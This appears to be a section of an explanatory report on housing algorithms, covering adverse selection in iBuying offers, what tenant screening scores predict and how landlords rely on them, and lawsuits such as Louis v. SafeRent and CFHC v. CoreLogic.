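With σ at 7%, the company overpays by about 5.6%, or $16,800 on a $300,000 home. Its low offers cannot make up for this because the owners refuse them, a problem economists call adverse selection.

A fee of 5.6% would cover the overpayment if the same owners still accepted. But owners whose offers were only slightly too high would get less than their homes are worth, so they would refuse, leaving those with the most excessive offers. If owners cared only about money, no fee would work, because every accepted offer would exceed the home's value by more than the fee.

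The company can break even only if owners will pay for a quick and certain sale. Let c be what that convenience is worth to an owner and f the fee, both as percentages of the home's value. The owner accepts when e is greater than f − c, so the break-even fee satisfies

f = E[e | e > f − c].

| Value of convenience to the owner | Break-even fee | Share of owners who accept |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14.0% | 6% |
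| 4% | 9.5% | 22% |
| 5.6% | 5.6% | 50% |
| 8% | 2.7% | 78% |

These fees cover only the overpayment. The company also has to pay for repairs, interest and the cost of reselling the home.

Real owners don't know exactly what their homes are worth. If their guesses also have independent errors of 7%, the average overpayment without a fee falls to 3.9%. But a median error of 7%, like the Zestimate's for off-market homes, implies a standard deviation of about 10.4% if the errors follow a bell curve, and an overpayment of 8.3%. An inspection reduces these errors only if the inspector finds what the model missed.

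Zillow Offers presumably faced adverse selection from the start, so adverse selection alone can't explain a sudden loss in the third quarter of 2021. A slowdown in price growth while homes waited for repairs would fit the timing better. The two problems also make each other worse. If the offers in the example became 5% too high on average, 76% of owners would accept instead of 50%, and the average overpayment would rise to 7.8%. The company would then buy the most homes when it was overpaying the most. Zillow bought three times as many homes as it sold that quarter, but rapid expansion and a renovation backlog could also explain that. Its records of refused offers would help distinguish these explanations.

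Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru studied such companies, known as iBuyers, in *Why Is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* (2020), before Zillow closed its iBuying business. They found that iBuyers earned a spread of about 5% between purchase and resale prices, and concentrated on markets where homes sell quickly and algorithms value them accurately. Making the fast offers that owners want leaves the company less time to discover what its algorithm missed. In the researchers' model, iBuying is profitable only for homes that are easy to value and sell, whose owners need the service least.

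Opendoor stayed in the business. When the housing market slowed in 2022, it widened the gap between its estimates of homes' values and its offers. Like a higher fee, a wider gap protects the company on each purchase but leads more owners to refuse. Opendoor's current pricing formula isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether the gap is large enough to cover its errors.

### Matching the test to the use

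A valuation model's accuracy depends on which homes it values and how the estimates are used. An auditor should therefore start with the decision the estimate will inform, then choose the homes and prices to test the model on.

| Use | Homes to test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate on a sale listing | Homes for sale | Estimate after listing and sale price |
| Home equity loan | Homes whose owners apply to borrow | Estimate at application and a new appraisal by someone who has not seen it |
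| Cash offer | Homes whose owners accepted | Total cost and resale price |

US regulators now require mortgage lenders to test their AVMs on random samples, but a random sample can still miss an error if it is drawn from the wrong population. In the adverse selection example, a random sample of all the company's offers would show an average error of zero. The 5.6% overpayment would appear only in a sample of the offers owners accepted.

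## What do tenant screening scores predict, and how do landlords use them?

Because records of rent payments are scarce, screening companies often build their scores to predict other signs of a failed tenancy, such as evictions and unpaid balances.

### What the companies say they predict

In 2001 the company behind SafeRent Score began selling it to small landlords. According to GlobeSt's *SafeRent Focuses on Small Multifamily Owners* (2001), the score predicted "the likelihood of eviction, skipping or owing funds at move-out." Skipping means leaving without paying the rent due. SafeRent Solutions' own page, *Predictive Scoring Model*, lists a broader set of outcomes: unpaid rent, lease termination and property damage. *Tenant screening services*, from MyRental, SafeRent's site for small landlords, adds that the score helps find tenants who stay longer.

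The credit bureau TransUnion sells ResidentScore, which runs from 350 to 850. TransUnion's *Property Managers Gain Greater Predictive Power to Help Further Decrease Future Evictions* describes version 3.0 as predicting whether a tenant will be evicted or skip out within 12 months. But TransUnion SmartMove's *ResidentScore tailored tenant screening* lists three outcomes: eviction, three or more late payments, and paying less than the full amount due. Findigs, a newer company, trains its risk tiers on how tenants paid after moving in, using leases from more than 400,000 units, according to its *Score the risk against reality*.

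The same tenant can succeed under one definition and fail under another. Someone who pays ten days late every month fails on SmartMove's list but may pass TransUnion's 12-month test. Someone who moves for a new job and pays the fee for breaking the lease has terminated the lease early, though the landlord may have lost nothing.

TransUnion's announcement doesn't explain what counts as an eviction, which could mean a court filing, a judge's order or a removal by the sheriff. It reports that version 3.0 is 4% more predictive than the previous version and outperforms standard credit models by 16%, but doesn't name the measure. SafeRent claims only that leases with higher scores are less likely to cause a loss "on average," which would be true of even a score only slightly better than chance. The advocacy group TechEquity complains in *Screened Out of Housing* (2024) that screening companies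 reveal little about how they validate their training data, how they weigh it, or whether they audit the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell which tenancies the developers labeled as failures.

### An eviction filing records a landlord's decision

If a company counts eviction filings as evictions, the outcome its score predicts depends on the landlord as well as the tenant. Lodermeier (2023), in *Racial Discrimination in Eviction Filing*, studied Philadelphia cases from 2006 to 2019 that involved only unpaid rent. Landlords there report the back rent a tenant owes when they file, and Lodermeier inferred tenants' race from their names and addresses. Among tenants with the same landlord and monthly rent, minority tenants owed about 4.5%, or $133, less than white tenants when the landlord filed.

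Those two figures imply that landlords filed against white tenants at a debt of roughly $2,950. A minority tenant who owed $2,900 could be in court while a white tenant who owed the same amount was not. A model trained on filings would count the first tenant as a failure and the second as a success. The difference in debt is probably too small to explain most of the racial gap in filings, since minority renters nationally are 42% more likely than white renters to face an eviction case, but it shows that the gap partly reflects landlords' choices. Lodermeier found that landlords could win back a property from minority tenants over smaller amounts of back rent, and seemed to file against them earlier for that reason.

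Some landlords file for eviction without wanting the tenant to leave. Wonyoung So (2022), in *Which Information Matters?*, reviews research by Philip Garboden and Eva Rosen on landlords who used the threat of eviction to collect late rent and fees while the tenant stayed. Almost half of all filings are linked to repeated filings against the same tenant. In Washington, DC, only 5.5% of the cases landlords filed in 2018 ended in an executed eviction, although some of the other tenants may have moved out first.

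Two tenants might both pay their rent late, on the 20th of every month. If one landlord charges a late fee while the other files an eviction case each month and withdraws it when the rent arrives, after a year the first tenant will have no eviction record and the second will have 12 filings. A score that also uses past filings as an input will count them against the second tenant again at the next application.

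### Nobody learns how rejected applicants would have paid

Findigs avoids much of this problem because it trains on payments, which are closer to what landlords care about. But it still faces the selective labels problem, because only people who got a lease have a payment record.

Suppose 100 people with an eviction record apply, and landlords accept only the 20 with the largest savings. Two of the 20 default. If 24 of the other 80 would also have defaulted, the true default rate for the whole group is 26%, but the rate in the company's data is 10%. A model that doesn't account for savings will underestimate the risk for the next applicant with an eviction record. A model can also overestimate the risk. If landlords accept people with eviction records only for overpriced apartments that nobody else wants, those tenants may default more often than the rejected applicants would have in ordinary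 apartments.

Selection can also make a useful measure seem to predict poorly. TransUnion's *TruVision Resident Score* advertises that version 4.0 predicts risk better than the ratio of rent to income. But if landlords already turn away applicants whose rent would exceed a third of their income, the data will contain few such tenants. The ratio could then seem to predict little about risk among tenants, even if it predicts risk well among applicants.

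### How well do the records predict evictions?

There is little independent evidence on this question, and most of the published numbers come from companies that sell scores.

An analysis by TransUnion found that 21.7% of evicted residents had a prior eviction, compared with 5.5% of other residents. The company says elsewhere that about 4% of rentals end in eviction. If the two sources define eviction in the same way, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a tenant with a prior eviction will have another:

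(0.04 × 0.217) / (0.04 × 0.217 + 0.96 × 0.055) ≈ 14%.

For a tenant without a prior eviction, the same calculation gives 3.3%. This fourfold difference in risk means that past evictions have some predictive value, although one legal scholar whom So cites called them "virtually useless" for predicting future ones. A prior eviction is still a weak basis for a blanket ban, because about 86% of tenants with one would not have another, and 78% of evicted tenants had no prior eviction. Debts that a previous landlord sent to a collection agency are a weaker predictor. In TransUnion's analysis, 13.2% of evicted residents and 6.2% of others had a record of such debts, which implies an eviction risk of about 8% for tenants with that record.

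These figures describe tenants whom landlords accepted, so the risk among all applicants with an eviction record could be higher or lower.

Credit records have a larger role in ResidentScore. RentSpree's *What is a Resident Score?* lists its factors as payment history (30%), use of available credit (26%), credit history (21%), credit availability (13%) and recent applications for credit (10%). RentSpree also mentions rental data, but the five weights add up to 100%, so any rental data must be part of one of them. MyRental, SafeRent's site for small landlords, now also describes a score with the same five factors in *TU Rental Score*.

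People who miss credit card payments may well be more likely to miss rent. But LeaseRunner (2026), which sells a competing score based on bank transactions and income, points out that ordinary credit scores don't consider income. The typical asking rent it cites, $1,979 a month, is 49% of income for an applicant who earns $4,000 a month and 25% for one who earns $8,000, but both applicants could have the same credit score.

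Other debts can also mislead landlords. CDT notes that some screening counts medical and student debt, and a tenant might leave a hospital bill unpaid to pay the rent. Debts matter even less for applicants with housing vouchers, because a public agency pays more than 73% of their rent on average, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al* by Cohen Milstein, the law firm that represented the plaintiffs.

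The evidence on criminal records is even thinner, and many reports don't separate arrests from convictions. Many of the sample reports in So's study showed an arrest, a charge and a sentence as if they were a single event. In New York, only 18.9% of felony arrests in 2019 led to a conviction, according to state figures cited in the study.

### How often are the records wrong?

Even a good predictor fails if the record it uses is wrong or belongs to someone else. *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records* (Porton, Gromis and Desmond, 2021) examined more than 3.6 million court records from 12 states. On average, 22% of the records were ambiguous about how the case ended or misrepresented the tenant's history. An ambiguous record is not necessarily false, since the tenant may have won, lost or settled. Tenants are harmed when a landlord or a program assumes that they lost.

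Screening companies add errors of their own when they match records to applicants. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB highlights accuracy problems in two reports on tenant background screening reports* (2022), the CFPB blamed many misattributed records on name-only matching and wildcard searches. In name-only matching, a company assigns a record to anyone with the same name, without checking a birth date or other identifier. A wildcard search can match a record to an applicant using only part of a name.

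False matches are far more likely for people with common names. Suppose 40 people in a county share a name and each has a 5% chance of having an eviction record. For each person, the chance that at least one of the other 39 has a record is 1 − 0.95³⁹, or about 86%. According to Rental Housing Journal's *CFPB Warns Tenant Screening Companies Over Name-Only Matching*, Rohit Chopra, then the CFPB's director, said that false matches were especially harmful for communities of color and also hurt small landlords, who lose good tenants because of inaccurate reports.

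Correcting a tenant screening report doesn't always keep the error out of later ones. The CFPB received about 4,500 complaints about obstacles to correcting errors, and some renters saw the same wrong information on later reports. Sealing a court record can also come too late to keep it out of screening data. *The “Scarlet E”* (Liao, Ortuzar and colleagues, 2025) compared eviction cases in Cook County, Illinois, with a commercial database used for tenant screening. Only 0.4% of the cases sealed at filing appeared in the database, while nearly all of those left public at first and sealed later were still there.

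The same study estimated how a public record affects tenants, whatever the outcome of the case. Illinois stopped sealing new cases in April 2022. Compared with tenants whose cases were sealed, those with public cases were 5.5 percentage points more likely to move within a year and 3.1 points more likely to be living with friends or relatives out of economic need. The study found no effect on homelessness and no clear effect on credit.

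### What do landlords do with a report?

Nearly 90% of landlords who do their own screening use eviction records, according to a 2022 Urban Institute survey that CDT cites. An experiment by So tested how landlords interpret these records. It involved 209 landlords recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each landlord judged 25 invented applicants, all with roughly "fair" credit and no names.

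One group of landlords saw only that an applicant had a record. A second group saw a risk score of low, mid or high and could click through to the details. A third saw the details but no score. An eviction case scored "mid" if it was dismissed, was settled or had no recorded outcome, and "high" if it ended in an eviction order. The table converts the study's odds ratios into the share of applicants landlords accepted, including those asked for a larger deposit.

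| Applicant's record | Landlord sees only that a record exists | Landlord sees a risk score, with details a click away | Landlord sees details but no score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No eviction or criminal record | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| Eviction case without an eviction order | 74% | 65% | 74% |
| Eviction order | 73% | 42% | 68% |

Details alone did not help tenants who had avoided an eviction order, since landlords accepted 74% of them whether or not they could read how the case had ended. The gap between 74% and 68% in the last column could be due to chance. Adding a score had a much larger effect on tenants with an eviction order, whose acceptance rate fell to 42%. For eviction cases without an order, the drop to 65% is not statistically significant by itself. But when the study combined eviction and criminal records, a "mid" score significantly reduced acceptance relative to applicants with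 no record.

The study attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system even when better information is available. The experiment is good evidence that scores influence landlords, but it doesn't show that they lead to worse decisions. Only the landlords who saw scores clearly distinguished a dismissed case from an eviction order. Because the applicants were invented, nobody could check whether the scores were right. The decisions also had no consequences for the landlords, 87% of whom managed fewer than 10 units.

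In written comments, about half of the landlords who explained their approach said they applied a blanket rule to eviction records. One called the eviction process "time consuming and not worth the risk." By contrast, 60% said they considered the details of criminal records.

Surveys give a rough idea of how often landlords defer to a score. In the TechEquity survey of about 400 California landlords, conducted with the same researcher, 37% said they followed the company's score or recommendation and 60% said they reviewed it individually. Landlords with fewer than five units made up 57% of the sample but 62% of those who followed the score or recommendation.

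TechEquity also reports that 38% of landlords never see the underlying records, because they receive only a score or only a recommendation. That figure may be too high, since the answer choices described a score or recommendation with "high-level information on the tenant," and these landlords may have seen a summary. About half of the sample used Zillow's screening service, which TechEquity says provides the records and no score, so some respondents may not have known exactly what they were getting.

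Interviews show that landlords still use their own judgment when screening tenants. Eva Rosen, Philip Garboden and Jennifer Cossyleon interviewed 157 landlords and property managers in Baltimore, Cleveland, Dallas and Washington, DC. According to So's summary of their findings, large landlords relied more on software and fixed rules, while small landlords relied more on "gut checks" and informal relationships. Among landlords with one to five units, 59% checked eviction records, 56% checked criminal records and 44% checked credit.

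The American Sociological Association's *Study Explores the Role of Landlords in Housing Discrimination* reports that, because of segregation, these landlords were often choosing among applicants of the same race. NLIHC's *Racial Stereotypes Pervade Tenant Screening Processes* (2021) reports that applicants still often had to present themselves as exceptions to racial stereotypes to seem like good tenants.

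### How a cutoff becomes the decision

A score only ranks applicants until someone chooses a cutoff. If the cutoff is 600, the software can recommend rejecting an applicant with 598 and accepting one with 602, although their risks are almost identical. A leasing agent who sees only "accept" or "decline" can't tell that the score was close to the cutoff, or that it was low because of a court case that a judge dismissed. CDT recounts that in the CrimSAFE case, the landlord's report mentioned only "disqualifying" criminal records and gave no details.

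To set a sensible cutoff, a landlord needs to know the probability of a bad outcome at each score. A score of 600 on a scale from 350 to 850 doesn't by itself give the landlord that probability. TransUnion provides expected rates of eviction and skipping by score range, which are more useful than a ranking alone. But those rates come from past tenants, so they may not hold for a landlord with different rents or applicants.

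The best cutoff also depends on who else is applying. Suppose again that a good tenancy earns the landlord an extra $2,000, but that an eviction costs $5,000, TransUnion's average. At the 14% risk calculated above, accepting an applicant with a prior eviction earns the landlord about $1,010 on average. At 3.3%, accepting an applicant without one earns about $1,770. Either is better than leaving the apartment empty, but a landlord who has both applicants will choose the one without a prior eviction.

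In a crowded rental market, every landlord may have an applicant without an eviction record. They could then all reject someone with a 14% risk, even though each would expect to profit from renting to that person. A more accurate score would not solve this problem, because each landlord is already choosing the lower-risk applicant.

### The case for screening

Landlords do lose money on evictions, although the $5,000 average comes from a company that sells screening. At that average and an eviction rate of 4%, the owner of 500 apartments can expect about 20 evictions costing $100,000 in total, and can budget for them. The owner of one apartment will usually lose nothing but may occasionally lose several months' income at once. This risk may be why small landlords care so much about eviction records, and it is a reasonable motive for using a score.

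The interviews also lend some support to the industry's argument that set criteria are better than gut feeling, since landlords who trusted their own judgment often drew on racial stereotypes. But set criteria can still reproduce differences in how earlier landlords treated their tenants. If landlords in Philadelphia file for eviction earlier against minority tenants, a screening company that applies the same rule to every filing will pass that difference on to the next landlord.

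The strongest argument against hiding eviction records is that some landlords, knowing that Black renters are more likely to have one, may avoid Black applicants altogether, including the majority with no record. Something similar seems to have happened in hiring. Liao and colleagues cite two studies that found more discrimination against Black and Hispanic men after governments barred employers from asking job applicants about criminal history.

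It is unclear whether sealing eviction records has the same effect. Liao and colleagues could not test this because Illinois's policy was temporary and landlords had little reason to change their habits. They add that landlords without access to records might also raise rents or demand larger deposits, which would shift part of the cost to tenants who have never faced an eviction case.

Limits on screening can also fail if landlords find ways around them. *We Go Totally Subjective* (2020) is a case study of landlords in Seattle, one of the first cities to regulate how landlords screen and choose applicants. Earlier interviews, which So reviews, found that independent landlords often responded to such rules by protecting their discretion. Case studies and interviews can show how landlords adapt, but not how many applicants of each race gain or lose. A permanent law that sealed every new filing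 would allow a better test, because landlords would have time to change how they choose tenants, and researchers could compare acceptance rates by race before and after.

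## What did the tenant screening lawsuits establish?

Landlords can overrule a screening score, and screening companies have relied on that fact in court. Much of the litigation has therefore been about who makes the decision. The defendant in the two central cases, Louis v. SafeRent and Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic, was the same company under two names. The first case settled, and the company won the second. Neither court ruled on how well the company's product identifies bad tenants.

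### Louis v. SafeRent

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher that paid about 69% of her rent. A management company, Metropolitan Management Group, rejected her apartment application because her SafeRent Score was too low. She offered references from landlords and employers, but Metropolitan told her it did not accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening." She rented another apartment that cost $200 more a month. A second plaintiff, Monica Douglas, had a voucher that paid about 57% of her rent. Another landlord rejected her after a SafeRent screening, then accepted her when she appealed with help from a housing group.

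*Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Kelley, 2023) relies on the plaintiffs' account of SafeRent's score, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage. According to the complaint, the score runs from 200 to 800 and combines credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payment performance and eviction history. Each landlord sets a minimum score, and SafeRent's report then recommends accepting the applicant, declining, or accepting with conditions. Landlords can't change the formula, and SafeRent doesn't tell them how much weight each factor has.

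The plaintiffs complained that the score counted debts unrelated to renting. A nonprofit that joined the lawsuit said it often saw clients who had such debts but excellent rental histories. The plaintiffs also complained that the score ignored the part of the rent that a voucher pays directly to the landlord. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023), which sided with the plaintiffs on the legal questions, described the voucher as "one highly relevant factor" that the score allegedly failed to consider.

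### What should the score have predicted?

Cohen Milstein says housing authorities pay 73% of a voucher holder's rent on average, which would be $1,095 of a $1,500 rent, leaving the tenant to pay $405. Voucher holders generally pay about 30% of their household income in rent, so this tenant would earn about $1,350 a month. She would have about $945 left after paying her share, but without the voucher she would owe more than her entire income and would almost certainly fall behind.

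The landlord also has less rent to lose. The table assumes a tenant has a 10% chance of missing her share of a $1,500 rent in any month, and that the housing authority always pays its share.

| Share the housing authority pays | Tenant's share | Landlord's average monthly loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,500 | $150.00 |
| 57% (Douglas's voucher) | $645 | $64.50 |
| 69% (Louis's voucher) | $465 | $46.50 |
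| 73% (average) | $405 | $40.50 |

A landlord loses about as much rent from a tenant who owes $405 and misses 37% of her payments as from one who owes $1,500 and misses 10%.

A voucher that covers 73% of the rent reduces the landlord's loss from a failed tenancy by less than 73%, because it doesn't reduce court fees or repairs. Suppose an eviction costs the landlord three months of the tenant's share of the rent, plus $2,000 for court fees and repairs. The total is $6,500 for a tenant who owes the full $1,500 rent and $3,215 for one who owes $405, if the housing authority keeps paying its share until she leaves. If a good tenancy earns the landlord $2,000 more than turning the applicant away, the landlord should accept the first tenant when her risk of eviction is below about 24%, and the second when hers is below about 38%. A landlord who applies the 24% cutoff to both will reject some voucher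 holders who would have been profitable on average.

The score should therefore have predicted whether an applicant would pay her own share, and the landlord's cutoff should have reflected the smaller loss if she didn't. A model with no data on vouchers can't make that prediction. Suppose 1,000 tenants have identical poor credit files, and 100 of them have vouchers. If 30% of the tenants without vouchers default and 12% of those with vouchers do, the model will learn the group average of 28.2%. That is close to the true rate for the 900 tenants without vouchers, but more than double the rate for the 100 who have them.

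In its motion to dismiss the case, SafeRent Solutions (2022) replied that the plaintiffs' vouchers covered only part of their rent, and that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) lets landlords reject applicants for poor credit. A tenant's credit history might help predict whether she will pay her $405 share of the rent, but that doesn't justify leaving out the voucher.

The plaintiffs' side also overstated its case. Shennan Kavanagh of the National Consumer Law Center (2024), which represented the plaintiffs, said that "there is no evidence such data is predictive of tenants paying rent." Screening companies claim to have such evidence, though little of it is public, and the lawsuit didn't settle whether the data is predictive. Neither the 2023 ruling nor the order that ended the case includes the score's weights, exact training target or error rate for voucher holders.

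### The 2023 ruling

SafeRent argued that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to it because landlords make the housing decisions. Kelley rejected this argument in July 2023. The act forbids conduct that makes housing unavailable because of race, and it does not limit that ban to landlords. The plaintiffs alleged that SafeRent alone controlled the scores, sold them as a way to "automate human judgment," and sent landlords decisions that some landlords treated as final.

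SafeRent also argued that the plaintiffs had no evidence of a racial disparity in who got housing. The plaintiffs had not given rejection rates by race, or even their own scores, but they cited median credit scores from October 2021, which were 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. Kelley accepted the inference that Black and Hispanic applicants would be rejected more often under a score based largely on credit history. She declined to penalize the plaintiffs for not knowing the formula, since SafeRent kept it secret.

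The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how large the disparity is, which depends on how much weight the score gives to credit and where landlords set their cutoffs. Kelley left the question of which factors caused any disparity for a later stage, which the case never reached.

The judge also dismissed the claims against SafeRent under Massachusetts consumer protection law, because the plaintiffs had not alleged conduct egregious enough to count as an unfair practice. Under that ruling, a company could be liable for a discriminatory score without having behaved unscrupulously, as can happen when the score results from a specification failure.

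### What the settlement changed

The two sides went to mediation in November 2023. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) between Louis, Douglas and SafeRent, the company agreed to pay up to $2.275 million. Of this, $1.175 million, less the costs of running the settlement and any awards to the two plaintiffs, was for voucher holders whom Massachusetts landlords had rejected because of their scores. Up to $1.1 million was for the lawyers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts approved these terms in its *Final Approval Order* (2024) on November 20, 2024, and dismissed the claims against SafeRent. The company admitted no wrongdoing, and under the order, the settlement is not evidence of any.

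The agreement also revealed that SafeRent sells several versions of its score, including an "affordable" model, a "market" model and a "no-credit" model. For five years, SafeRent must follow different rules for each:

- With the affordable model, the landlord gets the applicant's records but no score and no recommendation based on one.
- With the market and no-credit models, the landlord gets a score only after certifying that the applicant is not using a voucher.

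SafeRent must also explain the difference between the models to landlords. The text doesn't limit these rules to customers in Massachusetts.

These rules restrict the score, but SafeRent does not have to change what it predicts, add vouchers to the formula or remove debts unrelated to renting. It also doesn't have to investigate whether an applicant has a voucher, so the rule for the market and no-credit models depends on landlords certifying this honestly.

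The agreement also lets SafeRent give landlords a credit score, such as a FICO score or VantageScore, as long as the report identifies who supplied it. This exception is large because a landlord who no longer gets a SafeRent Score for a voucher holder can apply a cutoff to that applicant's credit score instead. The credit score doesn't account for the voucher either, and it was designed to predict whether people repay loans.

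A settlement in Washington, DC, closed this gap for one landlord. According to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *D.C. Civil Rights Group Settles Tenant Screening Discrimination Case*, the apartment company AIR agreed not to consider the credit scores of applicants who use housing subsidies, as DC law already required. It also agreed not to reject applicants over evictions more than three years old or criminal records more than seven years old. AIR chooses its own criteria, so the settlement could change them directly.

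Only one part of the SafeRent agreement could lead to a better objective. If SafeRent wants to score voucher holders again during the five years, the National Fair Housing Alliance, or another organization both sides accept, must first find the new score valid for voucher holders. The agreement's definitions do not cover "valid", so an evaluator would have to decide whether to test how well the score ranks voucher holders by their risk of an eviction filing or how well it predicts whether they pay their $405. A score could do fairly well on the first test and still do poorly on the second.

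### CrimSAFE and the missing record

Carmen Arroyo lived in an apartment building in Windham, Connecticut. Her son Mikhail suffered a traumatic brain injury in 2015, and in April 2016 she asked to move to a larger apartment so that he could live with her. WinnResidential, which managed the building, ran a background check on him with CrimSAFE, a filter that searches a database of criminal records. CrimSAFE returned "Record(s) Found," and WinnResidential rejected him.

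According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023), the leasing staff did not tell Arroyo why and told her to get the report from the screening company. She did not learn until December that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which had been withdrawn by April 2017. Mikhail moved in that June, after Arroyo had filed a discrimination complaint with a state agency.

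CrimSAFE checks for criminal records that match the landlord's criteria and doesn't estimate an applicant's risk. The landlord selects types of offense, decides whether charges count as well as convictions, and sets how far back to look, up to seven years for charges and 99 years for convictions. Every matching record produces the same result. In this case, a matching record served as a proxy for danger to the property or the neighbors, and the leasing staff treated the result as a decision. The report included an instruction to "verify the applicability of these records," but the staff didn't have the records.

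The trial showed that every CrimSAFE user can see the full record by default, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), although advocates have often described the product as hiding the records from landlords. WinnResidential had changed the settings so that only senior managers could see the record, because it worried that leasing staff who earned commissions would approve people they shouldn't. Even though those managers had access, WinnResidential said in response to Arroyo's complaint that it didn't know the facts behind its criminal background findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports.

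### Who made the decision?

After a ten-day trial, the district court ruled for CoreLogic in July 2023 on the racial discrimination claims. It found that WinnResidential had decided which records mattered and whether to accept Mikhail, so CoreLogic had not made housing unavailable to him. The court wrote that no landlord using CrimSAFE "could reasonably believe that CoreLogic makes housing decisions for them."

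The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* urged the appeals court to throw out that judgment and send the case back. On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the result on the discrimination claims but corrected part of the reasoning. It held that the Fair Housing Act doesn't exclude screening companies or any other type of defendant. A plaintiff still has to prove that the company directly caused the loss of housing, and foreseeability alone is not enough. In this case, several choices by WinnResidential came between CoreLogic's product and the rejection.

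Arroyo argued that CoreLogic could have prevented the harm by not letting landlords screen for old records or for charges that never led to a conviction. The court said that federal law lets CoreLogic report convictions of any age and charges less than seven years old, and that offering those records to a landlord does not violate the Fair Housing Act. CoreLogic did not have to change its filter. Because Arroyo had already settled with WinnResidential, no court decided whether WinnResidential's criteria discriminated against Hispanic applicants, or whether a shoplifting charge predicts anything about a tenancy.

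The ruling does not necessarily protect a company that sells a score. The table compares what the plaintiffs alleged about the SafeRent Score with what the trial established about CrimSAFE.

| Choice | SafeRent Score | CrimSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Which records count | SafeRent | Landlord |
| How much each record counts | SafeRent | Any record that fits the landlord's criteria triggers the result |
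| Cutoff | Landlord, without knowing the formula | Landlord |
| Final decision | Landlord, who may treat the score as final | Landlord |

A court would probably hold SafeRent responsible if it focused on the first two rows, but might not if it focused on the last two. Kelley, who ruled six days after the CoreLogic trial decision, noted that it involved a different product and was made after the evidence had been presented. The appeals court's decision is binding in Connecticut, New York and Vermont, but not in Massachusetts. It also rests on the trial court's findings of fact, which appeals judges overturn only for clear error, so different evidence about a similar product could lead to a different result.

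The ruling gives vendors a reason to leave more choices to landlords, which may be bad for accuracy. A vendor with records from thousands of buildings could test which offenses, if any, predict a failed tenancy, but a landlord with 20 apartments can't. If vendors are safest legally when landlords pick the criteria, vendors have less reason to look for bad proxies, even though they are best placed to find them.

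The appeals court also made such cases harder to bring. Citing a 2024 Supreme Court decision about medical groups that opposed the abortion drug mifepristone, it held that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, which had joined Arroyo's lawsuit, could not sue in its own right merely because it had spent money investigating CoreLogic and educating the public. Kelley had let the Massachusetts nonprofit stay in the SafeRent case a year before the Supreme Court's decision. The nonprofit might still qualify, because it helps individual clients find apartments and said that low scores made this work harder. But a group that mostly does research and advocacy would now need an applicant willing to sue, and Arroyo took about eight months just to learn what the record was.

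### Wrong records

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) gives applicants a different kind of claim, based on the accuracy of their files. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used the act against three large screening companies, all of which settled.

- RealPage paid $3 million in 2018. The FTC alleged that its software could assign a criminal record to an applicant with the same last name if only the first name, middle name or date of birth was similar. Under such a rule, Maria Garcia could get the record of Marie Garcia.
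- AppFolio paid $4.25 million in 2020. The FTC alleged that it passed on records from another company without reasonable checks that they were accurate and belonged to the applicant, and that it reported some eviction cases and criminal charges that were too old to include.
- TransUnion and its rental screening business agreed to pay $15 million in 2023, in a case that the FTC brought with the CFPB. The agencies alleged that reports included sealed eviction cases and listed single cases more than once.

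The sums are larger than SafeRent's, and the fault is easier to prove because an investigator can compare a report with a court file and show that the record belongs to someone else. Investigators have no similar document for proving that a correct record is a bad predictor.

These cases concern the data rather than the objective. Stricter matching would protect Maria Garcia, but it wouldn't have helped Mikhail Arroyo, because the shoplifting charge was his and still pending when WinnResidential rejected him.

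Mikhail's mother used the FCRA to seek access to his file. CoreLogic at first demanded a power of attorney, which Mikhail could not grant because of his injury. The trial court awarded $1,000 plus punitive damages for this. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the award because she never supplied a valid copy of the court certificate that made her his conservator, even after CoreLogic agreed to accept one. The copies she sent did not show the required seal.

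### Software that refused vouchers automatically

The SafeRent Score allegedly ignored vouchers, while other software detected them and rejected applicants who had them. Federal law does not protect voucher holders as a group, but many states and cities do. Fair housing groups have argued that refusing vouchers discriminates by race, since Black renters are more likely to have them. In Philadelphia, about 13% of Black renters have vouchers, compared with 1.7% of white renters, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Housing Discrimination Complaint* (2024).

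The alliance and two Pennsylvania groups filed that complaint with HUD about Tenant Turner, a service that schedules apartment viewings. Tenant Turner asked renters a few questions, scored them from 1 to 10 and let those with a 6 or higher book a viewing. Landlords could switch off access for voucher holders, even in cities where refusing them was illegal. The company advertised that its software would help landlords "stay Fair Housing Act-compliant."

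The groups tested the website by posing as renters. On December 21, 2021, two testers asked about the same house in Charlotte, North Carolina. The tester with a voucher got a message that began "Sorry," while the tester with a job got an email inviting him to schedule a viewing. In 45 tests starting in late 2021, testers with vouchers could not book a viewing, even when they met the landlord's minimum income.

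The testers had picked listings already marked as closed to voucher holders, so their results show what the switch did but not how often landlords used it. Scans of the whole site are better evidence of how often it was used. In five scans between August 2022 and March 2023, the alliance counted more than 4,005 restricted listings, some of them in 54 cities and counties with laws against refusing vouchers. Some listings may have appeared in more than one scan.

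Tenant Turner had already settled a similar lawsuit with the Massachusetts attorney general in April 2022 and said it had disabled the switch. But the settlement covered only Massachusetts, and the complaint documents the same restrictions elsewhere as late as January 2024. A company can comply with a local settlement by changing a setting for one state and keeping the rule everywhere else.

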